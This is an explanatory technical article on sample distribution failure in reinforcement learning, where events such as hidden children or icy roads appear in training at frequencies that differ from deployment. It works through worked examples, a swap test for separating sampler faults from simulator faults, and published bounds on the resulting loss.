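# Sample distribution failure: when training shows a policy events at the wrong frequencies

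## What it means to train a policy on sampled events

Sample distribution failure is a fault in the training of systems that learn to make decisions, such as self-driving cars, robots and language models. Some kinds of situations come up more or less often in training than in real use, and the system learns habits that suit the training frequencies.

Suppose a car learns in simulation to pass parked vans, some of which hide a child who may step into the road. The car cannot see behind the vans, so it has to treat vans that look alike in the same way. Passing slowly takes a little longer at every van, while passing fast occasionally hits a child. The developers want the car to have plenty of practice with children, so they place one behind a large share of the simulated vans, and the car learns to crawl. On real streets, where a child behind a van is rare, it still crawls past every van and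 holds up traffic. The simulation reproduced children's movements and the car's braking accurately, but it put children behind too many vans. How slowly the car should pass depends on how often a child is there and on how heavily a collision weighs against lost time, and the developers had chosen how often children appeared to give the car practice, not to match real streets.

### The parts of a training regimen

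The car's *policy* is the rule that maps what the car has observed to what it does next, and is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The car acts, a scoring function returns a number called the *reward* (a small positive number for progress down the street, a large negative number for a collision), and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better results become more likely. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end, here one drive down one street. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard goal, which is to find the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor sets how much later rewards count.

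Most of this trial and error happens in software because, as Jiang (2023) notes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, real-world practice can bring extra cost and safety risks. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 essay, describes two kinds of simulator. A "digital twin" is a close replica of the real system, and developers deploy the policy trained in it directly. A "vibe simulator" is a rough sandbox for debugging the training pipeline. The effects of odd event frequencies in a digital twin carry over to the deployed policy, but odd frequencies in a sandbox do little direct harm because developers discard the sandbox policy and train the real one on real data.

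The *simulator* is the program that computes what happens next, given a situation and an action, such as how far the car slides or where the child is a tenth of a second later. The *sampler* is everything that decides which situations come up and how often. It may be a random draw that places the child, a list of recorded streets, or a rule for repeating episodes that went badly. For a language model, it is mainly the choice of training prompts. *Training Generalized Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a documentation page from the game-engine company Unity, describes a very simple sampler. The developer writes a file that gives adjustable parameters of the environment rules for drawing their values, such as a uniform distribution, and sets the number of simulation steps after which to draw again. A parameter without a rule keeps its default value throughout training, so the default also affects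 how often situations come up. If the default road is dry and the file has no rule for ice, the car never trains on ice.

An *event* is any kind of situation that can be counted, such as a child behind a van, ice on a stretch of road, or a question that has no answer. Its *training frequency*, q, is the share of training episodes or steps in which it occurs, and its *deployment frequency*, p, is the share of real use in which it occurs. The choice between counting episodes and counting steps matters when episodes vary in length, because an event confined to long episodes makes up a larger share of steps than of episodes.

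### Frequency as a weight

Sort the episodes so that each belongs to exactly one kind: no child behind the van, a child who stays put, a child who steps out. Write $R_i(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in episodes of kind $i$. Reinforcement learning on the sampled episodes then favours the policy with the largest value of

$$\sum_i q_i R_i(\pi),$$

while the people who will use the car want the largest value of

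$$\sum_i p_i R_i(\pi).$$

The simulator determines the $R_i$ and the sampler determines the $q_i$. Even if the simulator gets every $R_i$ right, the policy that maximizes the first sum can differ from the one that maximizes the second.

Each event counts in proportion to how often the sampler draws it, so frequency and reward are partly interchangeable. Drawing a rare event ten times as often has nearly the same effect on the sum as multiplying every reward in its episodes by ten. If a developer puts children behind vans ten times too often, the effect is to make the penalty for hitting a child about ten times larger, relative to the penalty for lost time elsewhere, without any visible change in the reward function.

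### Why developers depart from natural frequencies

Even if the second sum is the one that matters, drawing every event at its deployment frequency leaves the policy very few rare events to learn from. An event with probability p occurs about once every 1/p episodes. If that probability is one in 100,000, a training run of a million episodes contains roughly ten such events, and a run of 100,000 episodes has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. To learn by trial and error, the car must meet the situation, do badly, and meet it again before other episodes overwrite the correction. Ten scattered meetings give it almost no practice. If the developers instead draw the event in one episode out of ten, the same million episodes contain 100,000 of them, and the training frequency is ten thousand times the deployment frequency. This is called *oversampling*, and it is hard to see how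 a developer could do without it for very rare events.

The practice is older than its use in simulators. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey describes it for classifiers that predict rare outcomes such as loan defaults. A dataset with the natural proportions would have to be infeasibly large to contain enough defaults, so developers discard much of the common class. Storkey also gives a second reason, which applies to policies too. Because rare and common cases share the same model parameters, training can improve predictions on common cases that are already good enough while making predictions on rare cases worse.

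In theory, developers should then multiply each sample by the ratio p/q, its *importance weight*, so that averages over the training data match deployment again. Storkey reports that practitioners commonly skip this step, some through naivety and some because the uncorrected classifier appears to perform better. He sees some justification for the second group's choice. In an application such as predicting emergencies, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and the uncorrected skew crudely gives missed cases more weight. But the size of the skew depended on how much data the developers could process, and it would be a coincidence if it matched how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

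Often no person picks the training frequencies. A *curriculum* is a procedure that changes the training situations as the policy improves, usually to favour those it can learn most from. Prioritized Level Replay, for example, stores situations in which the policy's estimated shortfall from the best achievable result is large, and draws many of its training episodes from them. The frequencies therefore depend on the policy's weaknesses and change during training. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a recipe for training a humanoid robot to follow recorded movements, explicitly skews the frequencies by directing 15% of the simulator's restarts to the places where the policy intended for deployment still fails and to the seconds leading up to them.

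Jiang's thesis points out that even randomising training over a large space of simulated environments requires arbitrary assumptions about how to distribute the draws. Drawing road friction from a uniform distribution, for example, assumes that all values in the range are equally common on real roads, which is probably wrong.

### The failure and its two directions

In a sample distribution failure, the training algorithm fits the policy to the wrong mixture of events. This can occur even when the simulator models each event correctly, so it is a different kind of failure from a faulty simulator. The learned simulators in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), for example, were faulty because they almost never predicted a fall, while the policies trained in them kept falling.

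The same thing can happen without any reward. In imitation learning, a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. In *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, Wang and Yang (2026) calculated a small example that involved no robot. They took four contexts, in each of which an expert acts with fixed probabilities, and merged them in pairs so that the policy could not tell the two members of a pair apart. The best imitation for a merged pair then depends on how often each member appears in the data. Changing only that proportion changed the best action probabilities, although the expert's behaviour in every context stayed the same.

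In the van example, the van prevents the policy from telling whether a child is behind it, so the policy must learn one response for both cases. The child is a *hidden factor*, a feature of the situation that the policy cannot determine from what it has observed when it must act. If the policy can tell which event it faces, it can in principle learn a separate response to each, and the proportions of events in training matter much less.

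*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a sampler drawing an event too often. A car drives on roads that are occasionally icy, and the ice is hard to spot in advance. A curriculum tends to pick icy roads because the car has the most to learn there. The resulting policy may be too pessimistic and drive slowly even in fair weather, so it would do badly on real roads, where ice is rare.

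Sampling an event too rarely produces the opposite error. A car trained mostly on summer roads and then deployed in a northern winter will take bends at speeds that suit dry asphalt. In the extreme case, the sampler never draws an event that occurs in deployment, so the car gets no training on it. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that training and deployment cover the same range of settings and differ only in how often each setting occurs.

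The same policy can have both errors, because shares of training add up to 100%. A sampler that puts ice in half the episodes roughly halves the share of everything else, so another uncommon event, such as a cyclist without lights, may fall below its natural rate. Developers who check only the event they worried about would miss this.

Too low a share of an event is a different problem from too few examples of it. If the sampler draws ice at exactly its deployment frequency, the share is correct, but the car may still get too little practice. Jiang and colleagues warn that such a car may be optimal on average and still fail to drive safely on ice. They aim to keep the skewed draws but make the policy's updates reflect deployment frequencies, which they call *grounding*.

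### Names in the literature

"Sample distribution failure" is a description rather than a standard term. Machine learning has several established names for related problems, and someone looking for work on this one would need to search for most of them.

The broadest term is *dataset shift*, which covers any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in training and in use. *Covariate shift* is the special case in which only the frequency of the inputs changes and the relation between input and output stays the same. Storkey's example is a smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer from a given smoking habit. According to Storkey, a model that has the relation right needs no adjustment, so the term is misleading for the hidden child. If the input is what the car observes, the relation has changed, because the same view of the same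 van now goes with a different chance of a child. The closer match in Storkey's classification is *prior probability shift*, in which the frequency of the outcome changes but each outcome still produces the same observations. His example is a spam filter used after the proportion of spam has changed.

*Sample selection bias* arises when a case's chance of entering the training data depends on what the model is meant to predict. For instance, measuring the speed of cars passing a fixed point on a motorway catches too many fast drivers. Storkey also classes deliberate rebalancing as a selection bias whose size the developer knows.

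Jiang and colleagues introduced the term *curriculum-induced covariate shift* for the mismatch that a curriculum causes. They call it covariate shift because they count environment settings as inputs, including those the policy cannot observe, which they call aleatoric parameters. Their term is the closest established one to sample distribution failure, but it is too narrow, because a developer can produce the same mismatch without a curriculum by setting a number in a configuration file by hand.

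In imitation learning, "covariate shift" has yet another meaning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term for drift, in which the learner's small errors carry it into states that the expert rarely visited, where it performs worse. The policy's own actions cause this mismatch, and it can appear even when every episode starts from a correctly drawn situation.

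Writers on reinforcement learning classify distribution shifts by the part of the environment that changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists shifts in the initial state, the transitions, the reward, the observations and the implementation of the policy. A wrong share of icy roads fits most naturally under the initial state, if the sampler sets the ice before the episode begins. The survey by Da and colleagues traces the gap between simulation and reality to observation, action, transition and reward, and does not list event frequency separately. Event frequency could count as a transition problem, because a child stepping out from behind a van is formally a change of state that happens with some probability. But the repair would differ, because it changes the sampler's settings and leaves the physics code alone.

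## Telling a sampling fault from a fault in the simulator

A self-driving car that crawls past every parked van may have trained with simulated brakes that were too weak, so that only a slow car could stop for a child, or the sampler may have put children behind too many vans. Both faults lead to the same behavior. Engineers have to measure stopping distances on a test track to correct the brakes, but to correct the number of children they have to count children in street recordings and change a setting in the sampler.

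### One simulator, two samplers

The claim that showing too many children is a fault in how the simulator is used, and not in the simulator itself, rests on three premises. The first is that a simulator can be right about every situation without containing information about how common each one is. To compute whether a car stops in time, the program needs the child's position, the car's speed and the grip of the road, but not the number of other streets with children on them. Engineers can therefore check the simulator one situation at a time and, even if every check succeeds, learn nothing about the frequencies of those situations.

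Another premise is that changing the sampler alone can change the policy. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to walk over uneven ground. For each robot, they compared fourteen curricula that supplied different terrain, keeping the physics, learning algorithm and number of training steps the same. On a robot called Go1, success on random terrain of modest difficulty ranged from 24.6% to 64.0%. On another, Spot, all fourteen results were within 3.8 points of one another, so the sampler does not always matter this much. The Go1 gap probably also reflects how easily the robot could learn at all, since its best curricula used easy or low-difficulty terrain.

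In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent walks through a series of rooms and finally eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which one carries the reward in that episode. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. If the apple is correct in 70% of episodes, always eating the banana yields an average reward of 3.0, and always eating the apple yields 2.1. If a sampler made the apple correct in 90% of episodes, the averages would become 1.0 for the banana and 2.7 for the apple. The best policy would then be to eat the apple, although the rules of the game had not changed.

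The remaining premise is that how often events occur depends on where the policy is deployed. One driving simulator could serve both Lisbon and Tromsø, because ice obeys the same physics in both cities. But if the best speed on a road that might be icy differs between them, a policy trained on the frequency of ice in Tromsø is wrong for Lisbon. This is true even if the simulator is flawless, so improving its physics would not help.

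### Free parameters and transition rules

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this split a mathematical form. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is the usual description of a decision problem in which the policy sees only part of the situation. A POMDP consists of states $S$, actions $A$, observations $O$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function $\mathcal{I}$ that determines what the policy sees, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. To this Dennis and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of free parameters, which enter the transition function:

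$$\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S).$$

Here $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. The result is called an *underspecified POMDP* because it leaves the values of the free parameters open. Choosing those values, for example by putting a child behind the third van and ice on the second bend, gives an ordinary POMDP. This is often called a level, as in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025). The values may change at every time step within an episode.

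The sampler is mathematically separate from the simulator's transition function. Dennis and colleagues call it the "environment policy", a function that takes the policy under training and returns a probability distribution over sequences of parameter values. Domain randomisation, for example, draws the values uniformly and ignores the policy, while a minimax adversary picks the values on which the policy scores worst. In their illustration, both samplers use the same transition function, and the free parameters are the positions of blocks that an agent must walk around. Uniform draws scatter the blocks and seldom form a wall, while the adversary is rewarded for walling off the goal completely.

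In the weighted sum from the opening section, each setting $\theta$ replaces a kind of episode. Its probability under the sampler, $P(\theta)$, replaces $q_i$, and the policy's expected total reward in that setting, $U^{\theta}(\pi)$, replaces $R_i(\pi)$. A simulator fault makes some of the $U^{\theta}$ wrong, while a sampling fault makes only $P$ wrong. An error in $P$ matters mainly when the parameter is a hidden factor.

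### Where a training regimen sets its frequencies

In working code, $P(\theta)$ rarely sits in one file. Someone who wants to know it should look in at least these places:

- A scenario library is a collection of recorded or hand-built situations. If the sampler picks files at random, an engineer who adds fifty variants of a lorry cutting in has made lorries cut in more often, perhaps without meaning to.
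- Start states and resets fix where each episode begins. If the regimen puts a fallen robot back just before the spot where it fell, the robot meets that spot again and again.
- Randomised physics means drawing quantities such as friction, mass or wind from ranges. The ends of the range and the shape of the distribution decide how often the floor is slippery.
- A curriculum shifts the draws as the policy improves.
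- Replay priorities decide which stored experience the training algorithm uses again. An icy bend that occurs once and enters five updates counts about five times.
- Filters discard tasks, for instance those that the policy always solves. Each discarded task raises the share of the ones that remain.
- Episode cut-offs end a run after a fixed number of steps. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based test worlds, stop every episode after 100 steps at most. Most of the robots in the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues walk for 300 steps of 0.02 seconds, or six seconds. A stumble that takes ten seconds to build up never occurs in such an episode.

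These settings affect one another, so the value of any one of them can mislead. *BlinkMimic* separates three distributions over the recorded movements that its robot has to follow. The first is where episodes restart, which the developer controls. The second is where the robot then spends its time, which also depends on how well it moves. The third is over the states used for updates, which come from a buffer of past experience and lag behind what the robot is currently doing. Only the third determines what the policy practises, so a developer who wants the true training frequency of an event should count it in the data used for updates.

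### The swap test

A developer can tell the two faults apart by changing only the sampler, keeping the simulator's rules, the reward, the network and the amount of training the same. The developer estimates from deployment records how often each situation occurs, samples the situations the simulator can already produce at those frequencies, and trains a new policy from scratch. If the new policy no longer misbehaves in deployment, or in a trial that stands in for it, the fault was in the sampling.

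A better score inside the simulator can't tell the two faults apart, since a policy tends to score well on the mixture it trained on whether or not the physics is accurate. The test also needs more than one run per setting. In the quadruped benchmark, five runs of one curriculum on one robot averaged 70.3% success with a standard deviation of 26.4 percentage points, so two runs with identical settings could easily differ by more than the effect being tested.

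Jiang and colleagues effectively ran a swap test, though for another purpose. They trained a simulated racing car on tracks with invisible black ice, using a curriculum based on Prioritized Level Replay. Tested at the ice frequencies intended for deployment, the car earned an average return of 543 (standard error 21). They then redrew the ice at its deployment frequencies while the curriculum still chose the tracks, a method they call *naive grounding*. The average return rose to 618 (standard error 6), with the physics unchanged. The curriculum had shown the car too little ice. The researchers suspect this happened because easy, ice-free tracks offered higher returns and so left more room for an apparent shortfall. The test didn't require them to guess whether the car had seen too much ice or too little. But the experiment could not have revealed a simulator fault, because the same simulator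 also stood in for deployment.

If the fault remains after the swap, the simulator is not necessarily the cause. In the fruit experiment, sampling everything at the correct frequencies gave an agent whose average return levelled off at around 1.0, when 3.0 was possible. The agent got too little useful practice at crossing up to eight rooms and kicking open locked doors to reach the fruit. When Jiang and colleagues kept a curriculum over the number of rooms and corrected only how often the apple was the right choice, the agent learned to solve more complex layouts. It is therefore better to correct the frequency of the suspect hidden factor first and leave helpful parts of the curriculum in place.

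Training on the failing situation alone can also help to distinguish a lack of practice from faulty physics. In *BlinkMimic*, the robot soon stopped failing on the hardest of 40 recorded movements when it trained on that movement alone. When it trained on all 40, the moments before the hard part of that movement received about 1% of the practice. The simulator was evidently good enough for the robot to learn the movement, at least when tested in that same simulator.

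### Four hard cases

Wrong tyre friction is usually a simulator fault. Suppose the tyre model gives a wet road the grip of a dry one. If the developers redraw wet roads at their true frequency, the car still learns the wrong braking distance on them, so the swap test doesn't remove the fault. Adding ice until the car slows down might make its average speed look right, but it would drive too slowly on dry roads and too fast on wet ones. The swap test therefore uses deployment frequencies rather than whichever frequencies improve the behaviour. Friction can also be wrong because of a sampling fault. If the tyre model is correct for every friction value but the sampler draws only values typical of summer, the developers need to change the sampler's range, not the tyre model.

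Changing how scenarios are sampled cannot produce an event that the simulator is unable to generate. If the program has no way to make a child run out from between two vans, then no value of $\theta$ corresponds to that event, and the developers have to write new code. The training data looks the same when the simulator can generate the event but the sampler never draws it, because the event's frequency is zero in both cases. A simple way to tell the two faults apart is to try to set up the event by hand.

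A gust of wind is harder to classify, because programmers often write its probability into the transition rule. Suppose the code for a drone applies a sideways push in one step out of fifty, while real gusts come in one step out of five hundred. In an underspecified POMDP, the programmer can take the random draw out of the rule and make the gust a free parameter. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot whose free parameters are extra forces at each time step. The sampler then decides when a gust comes and how strong it is, and the simulator computes how the drone moves. "One in fifty" is now a training frequency, and the developers can run the swap test on it. If the simulated drone moves the wrong way when a gust hits it, the fault is in the simulator.

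This separation may not be possible in a learned simulator, often called a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The probability of an event may be spread across its weights, with no single number to edit. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks such frequencies from the outside by running the same robot policy in the world model and in a reference environment. It compares how often the policy fails because it chose a wrong target or order of steps, and how often because it carried out a sensible step badly. If a world model starts from the right situations but still gets such a frequency wrong, its developers will probably have to retrain or adjust it, so in practice this is a simulator fault.

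Near misses have no fixed deployment frequency, because it depends on how the policy drives. A cautious car has fewer of them than a reckless one on the same streets. In the notation above, their frequency is

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,\Pr(\text{near miss} \mid \theta, \pi),$$

which changes with $\pi$ even if $P$ stays the same. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) draws the same distinction between shifts in the training data that a curriculum causes and changes that come from the policy as it learns.

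*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives a small example of what goes wrong when developers take such frequencies from an older policy. Simulated users open with request A or request B equally often, and the developers want to simulate only successful conversations. The old assistant always succeeds with A and succeeds half the time with B, so two thirds of its successful conversations begin with A. A stricter new assistant succeeds with half of the A requests and a tenth of the B requests, so five sixths of its successful conversations begin with A. A simulator that still draws A two thirds of the time has the wrong mixture for the new assistant, even if it imitates users perfectly.

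A library of near misses from human drivers has the same weakness, because it reflects how those people drove. For the swap test, developers should match the frequencies of events that don't depend on how the car drives, such as rain or a lorry driver changing lanes without looking, and let the near misses result from the car's own driving. If these outside events match deployment and the same policy still has many more near misses on real roads than in simulation, developers should next check the simulator, for instance its model of how other drivers react.

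### Whether a different sampler is a different environment

Someone could object that event probabilities are part of what an environment is. Leike and colleagues define an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a probability distribution for the first state. A developer who changes the share of episodes that start on an icy road changes that distribution, and so changes the environment. On this view, the car that crawls past vans learned the right policy for the environment it trained in, but that environment was the wrong one, and "a wrong environment" is a fair description of a faulty simulator.

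A programmer can move a probability between the transition rule and a random draw at the start of the episode, so no definition will settle where the simulator ends and the sampler begins. Two of the gridworlds show this. In one, a robot that steps on a certain cell has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the episode ends, and this chance is part of the transition rule. In the other, a random draw at the start of each episode decides, also with a 50% chance, whether a supervisor is present. The programmers could have drawn the interruption at the start of the episode too, and the robot would have faced the same problem as long as it could not see the result before reaching the cell.

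Separating the two faults is useful because fixing them takes different data and often different people. Someone who calls both "a wrong environment" still has to decide whether to measure tyres or count icy mornings. The distinction also lets a company validate its physics code in Lisbon and reuse it in Tromsø with new frequencies. A doubtful case such as the gust can reasonably be called a sampling fault if the developers could repair it by changing how often something happens without changing its consequences.

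### Studies that attribute failures to agent or environment

Recent work on attribution mostly makes a different distinction, between an agent that fails a possible task and a task that nobody could complete. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this called AIProbe. It samples an environment's adjustable parameters evenly across their ranges and generates 10,000 combinations of environment and task for each random seed. A search program that does not use the agent's policy then looks for a sequence of actions that completes each task. AIProbe records an agent error if the search succeeds and the agent fails, and an environment error if no solution exists.

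The researchers tested standard agents and versions that they had damaged on purpose, by hiding part of the state from the agent, by giving it a poor reward function, or both. These are their average counts over ten seeds:

| Test domain | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks | Agent errors, standard agent | Agent errors, both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 96 |
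| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 675 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

In the lava test, the method showed that retraining the standard agent to fix its failures would have been wasted effort, because the agent had completed every task that was possible. Error counts don't reliably measure an agent's quality. In the aircraft test, the damaged agents had fewer errors because they flew faster and so avoided some collisions. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 combinations. AIProbe could not attribute errors for a simulated two-legged walker, because its search requires the same actions to have the same effects each time.

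AIProbe would record many sampling faults as agent errors, since by design it does not locate the step in training that went wrong. It would miss others because it checks only whether the agent completes the task. A car that crawls past every van but still arrives would pass. The search program also tests its actions in the same simulator as the agent, so a wrong tyre model would affect both and go unnoticed.

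In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the simulator. They used a language model to generate 500 imitation websites for training agents to shop, book and fill in forms. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites were possible, because of defects such as dead links and missing buttons. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. An agent trained with the full method completed 58.7% of tasks on sites it had not seen. Without the check that each task was possible, 75.6% of tasks were possible and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

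These repairs changed the websites' rules, so they were simulator repairs. They also made possible tasks a much larger share of training, and that change alone may account for part of the gain. The researchers compared five training conditions with different combinations of checks and rewards, but none kept the raw websites and removed only the impossible tasks, which would have separated the two effects.

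## Working out whether the mismatch changes the best policy

A policy can be exactly right for deployment even if the sampler drew an event thousands of times too often during training. Whether it is depends mostly on how much the policy can find out before it has to act. If developers know roughly how often the event happens, how reliable the sensors are and how bad each kind of mistake is, they can often use simple arithmetic to work out whether the mismatch changes the best policy before they train anything.

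### When frequency drops out

Jiang and colleagues derived the condition under which frequencies stop mattering. Write $\tau$ for the history, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode. $P(\theta)$ is again the frequency of a setting $\theta$ under the sampler, and $\overline{P}(\theta)$ is the frequency of that setting in deployment. The policy doesn't know $\theta$, so the value of following policy $\pi$ from this point on is an average over the settings that could have led here:

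$$\overline{V}(\pi\mid\tau)=\sum_\theta \overline{P}(\theta\mid\tau)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta).$$

$V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta)$ is the reward the policy can expect from here on if the setting is $\theta$. Its weight, $\overline{P}(\theta\mid\tau)$, is the posterior probability of $\theta$, which is the probability of that setting given the history. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the frequency of the setting times the likelihood of the history in that setting:

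$$\overline{V}(\pi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;\sum_\theta \overline{P}(\theta)\,\Pr(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta).$$

The constant that the second formula omits is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The value during training follows the same formula with $P$ in place of $\overline{P}$. The likelihood depends on the simulator's rules and on the policy's earlier choices. Those choices depended only on what the policy had observed, so their probabilities multiply every term by the same factor.

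Now suppose that only one setting, $\theta^*$, could have produced the history. The likelihood is zero for every other setting, so only the $\theta^*$ term of the sum remains. The posterior probability of $\theta^*$ is 1 whatever its frequency was, so the value is $V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta^*)$ in both training and deployment. This relies on the opening section's assumption that the sampler draws every setting that occurs in deployment.

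If several settings could have produced the history, the frequencies stay in the formula and the best action can change. It stays the same if one action is best in every remaining setting, or if the weights change too little to make another action better. In the fruit experiment described above, eating the apple is the better choice only if the apple is correct in more than 10/13 of episodes, or about 77%. The intended frequency was 70%, so the best policy is to eat the banana. That would still be the best policy if the sampler made the apple correct in only 20% of episodes, even though 20% is far from the intended frequency.

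The condition applies to each history separately. A child behind a van is a hidden factor until the child steps out, after which the frequency of hidden children no longer affects what the car should do. Jiang and colleagues also count a factor as hidden if finding it out would be impractical, as it would be for a car to stop at every van until someone had looked behind it. They see no such problem in training where the developers tell the policy its goal at the start, because a curriculum can then choose goals at any frequency without changing the best way to reach each one.

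Many histories reveal a factor's value only gradually. In the black-ice driving task, Jiang and colleagues gave each track its own chance of ice per piece of road, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15. The average chance is 1/16, or about 6%. A car that has crossed $n$ pieces and found $k$ of them icy should estimate the chance for the next piece as $(1+k)/(16+n)$. If a sampler used the parameters 8 and 8 instead, the average would be 50%, and its policy's estimate at the start line would be eight times too high. After 100 pieces of which 6 were icy, the correct estimate would be 6% and the policy's would be 12%. After 1,000 pieces with 60 icy ones, they would be 6.0% and 6.7%. If the car can detect the ice it crosses, the wrong frequency therefore does most of its harm early in the episode.

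### The van in numbers

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to the delay from braking at a van and a loss of 1,000 to hitting a child. Braking always prevents the collision, and a car that doesn't brake always hits a child who is there. The expected loss from not braking is then 1,000 times the probability that a child is there, so the car should brake when that probability exceeds 0.001.

In deployment, a child stands behind one van in 100,000. In training, the developers put a child behind one van in ten. The car has a sensor that reads either "clear" or "alarm". "Clear" is 50 times as likely without a child as with one, and "alarm" is 200 times as likely with a child as without, so the sensor sounds the alarm for about 98% of hidden children and about 0.5% of vans with no child behind them.

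The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a child is there divided by the probability that there is none. A reading multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that reading when a child is there divided by its probability when there is none. The ratio is 200 for "alarm" and 1/50 for "clear". The threshold of 0.001 corresponds to odds of 1/999.

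| What the car has observed | Odds of a child, training | Best action | Odds of a child, deployment | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.11 | Brake | 0.00001 | Pass |
| "Clear" | 0.0022 | Brake | 0.0000002 | Pass |
| "Alarm" | 22 | Brake | 0.0020 | Brake |
| Child in plain view | Certain | Brake | Certain | Brake |

The best policy for the training frequencies brakes at every van without using the sensor, because even after a clear reading the odds of a child are twice the threshold for braking. At the deployment frequencies, only an alarm from the sensor justifies braking at a van. Both policies brake for a child in plain view, because an empty van never produces that sight and so the frequency of children no longer affects the decision.

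Over 100,000 real vans, the trained policy brakes every time, for a total penalty of 100,000. A car that brakes only on an alarm brakes about 491 times and hits a child about once in five million vans, for a total penalty of about 511. The trained policy's penalty is therefore almost 200 times that of the best policy. It is even 100 times that of a car that never brakes for hidden children, which would hit one child per 100,000 vans, for a penalty of 1,000.

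With this sensor, braking only on an alarm remains the best deployment policy for any collision penalty between about 500 and five million. A reader who thinks 1,000 is too small a penalty for hitting a child would therefore have to raise it to more than about five million to justify the trained policy. Putting a child behind every tenth van in training multiplied the odds of a child being there by about 11,000, which changes the best policy as much as raising the collision penalty to about 11 million would.

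All of these figures are based on the developers wanting the lowest average cost. If they instead want the lowest cost in the worst case, they don't need the frequencies. At a van that hides a child, a car that waits for the alarm costs about 21 on average, because it misses 2% of children, while the crawling car, which always brakes, costs 1 whether or not a child is there. Someone who judged policies by their worst case would therefore choose the crawling car on purpose. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) mentions a similar "min-max" rule as a way to avoid estimating frequencies. The drawback is that rare bad cases then determine what the policy does in all the common ones.

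### How much mismatch the policy can tolerate

The example also shows which training frequencies would leave the best policy unchanged. A clear reading brings the odds below the threshold if children stand behind fewer than about one van in 21. The developers could therefore have put children behind 4% of the vans, which is 4,000 times the real rate, without changing the best policy. They had much less room to undersample. If the sampler drew a child less often than once in 200,000 vans, which is about half the real rate, the best policy would ignore even the alarm.

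The same comparison can be made for sensor readings. Let $t$ be the threshold odds, here 1/999. The training and deployment policies disagree about a reading whose likelihood ratio $L$ satisfies

$$t\,\frac{1-q}{q} \;<\; L \;<\; t\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With the van's numbers, the mismatch changes the best policy only if $L$ lies between about 1/111 and 100. The alarm, at 200, is strong enough that the car should brake under either frequency. The clear reading, at 1/50, falls inside the range. If engineers improved the sensor until "clear" was 120 times likelier without a child than with one, the mismatch would no longer affect the best policy, although the sampler would still be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Two clear readings in a row would have the same effect if they were independent, because their combined ratio would be 1/2,500. But readings of the same van are seldom independent, since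 whatever hid the child from the first probably hides the child from the second.

Few real tasks have two readings and one decision. For longer ones, theory can at least limit the loss. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, studied policies that learn from a sample of tasks and then face a new one. They proved that a policy which is optimal for the wrong task frequencies costs at most

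$$2\,C_{\max}\,T\,\lVert P-\overline{P}\rVert_1$$

more than the best policy. $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, $T$ is the number of steps, and the last factor adds up the absolute differences between training and deployment frequencies over all settings. The reason is simple. Moving from one set of frequencies to the other can change the expected cost of any policy by at most $C_{\max}\,T$ times that distance. The trained policy can look that much better in training than it is, and the policy that would be best in deployment can look that much worse, which accounts for the factor of two.

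For the van, this bound is 400 per van, while the true loss is slightly under 1, so the developers learn nothing from it. The bound is more useful for small errors. If the sampler drew a child twice in 100,000 vans instead of once, the bound would be 0.04 per van, and the true loss would be zero because the best policy would stay the same.

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) proved a related bound for Thompson sampling, a method that draws one guess about the situation from its current posterior at each step and acts as if the guess were true. The loss from starting with the wrong frequencies grows at most with the square of the number of steps, and no better rate is possible in the worst case. They also explain why wrong starting frequencies often matter less in long tasks. If the policy initially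 gives the true situation even a tiny probability, enough observations will eventually correct the error. Short tasks may not provide enough observations. A news site that recommends articles to a new visitor may get only a few attempts before the visitor leaves, and the car has only a second or so before it reaches the van.

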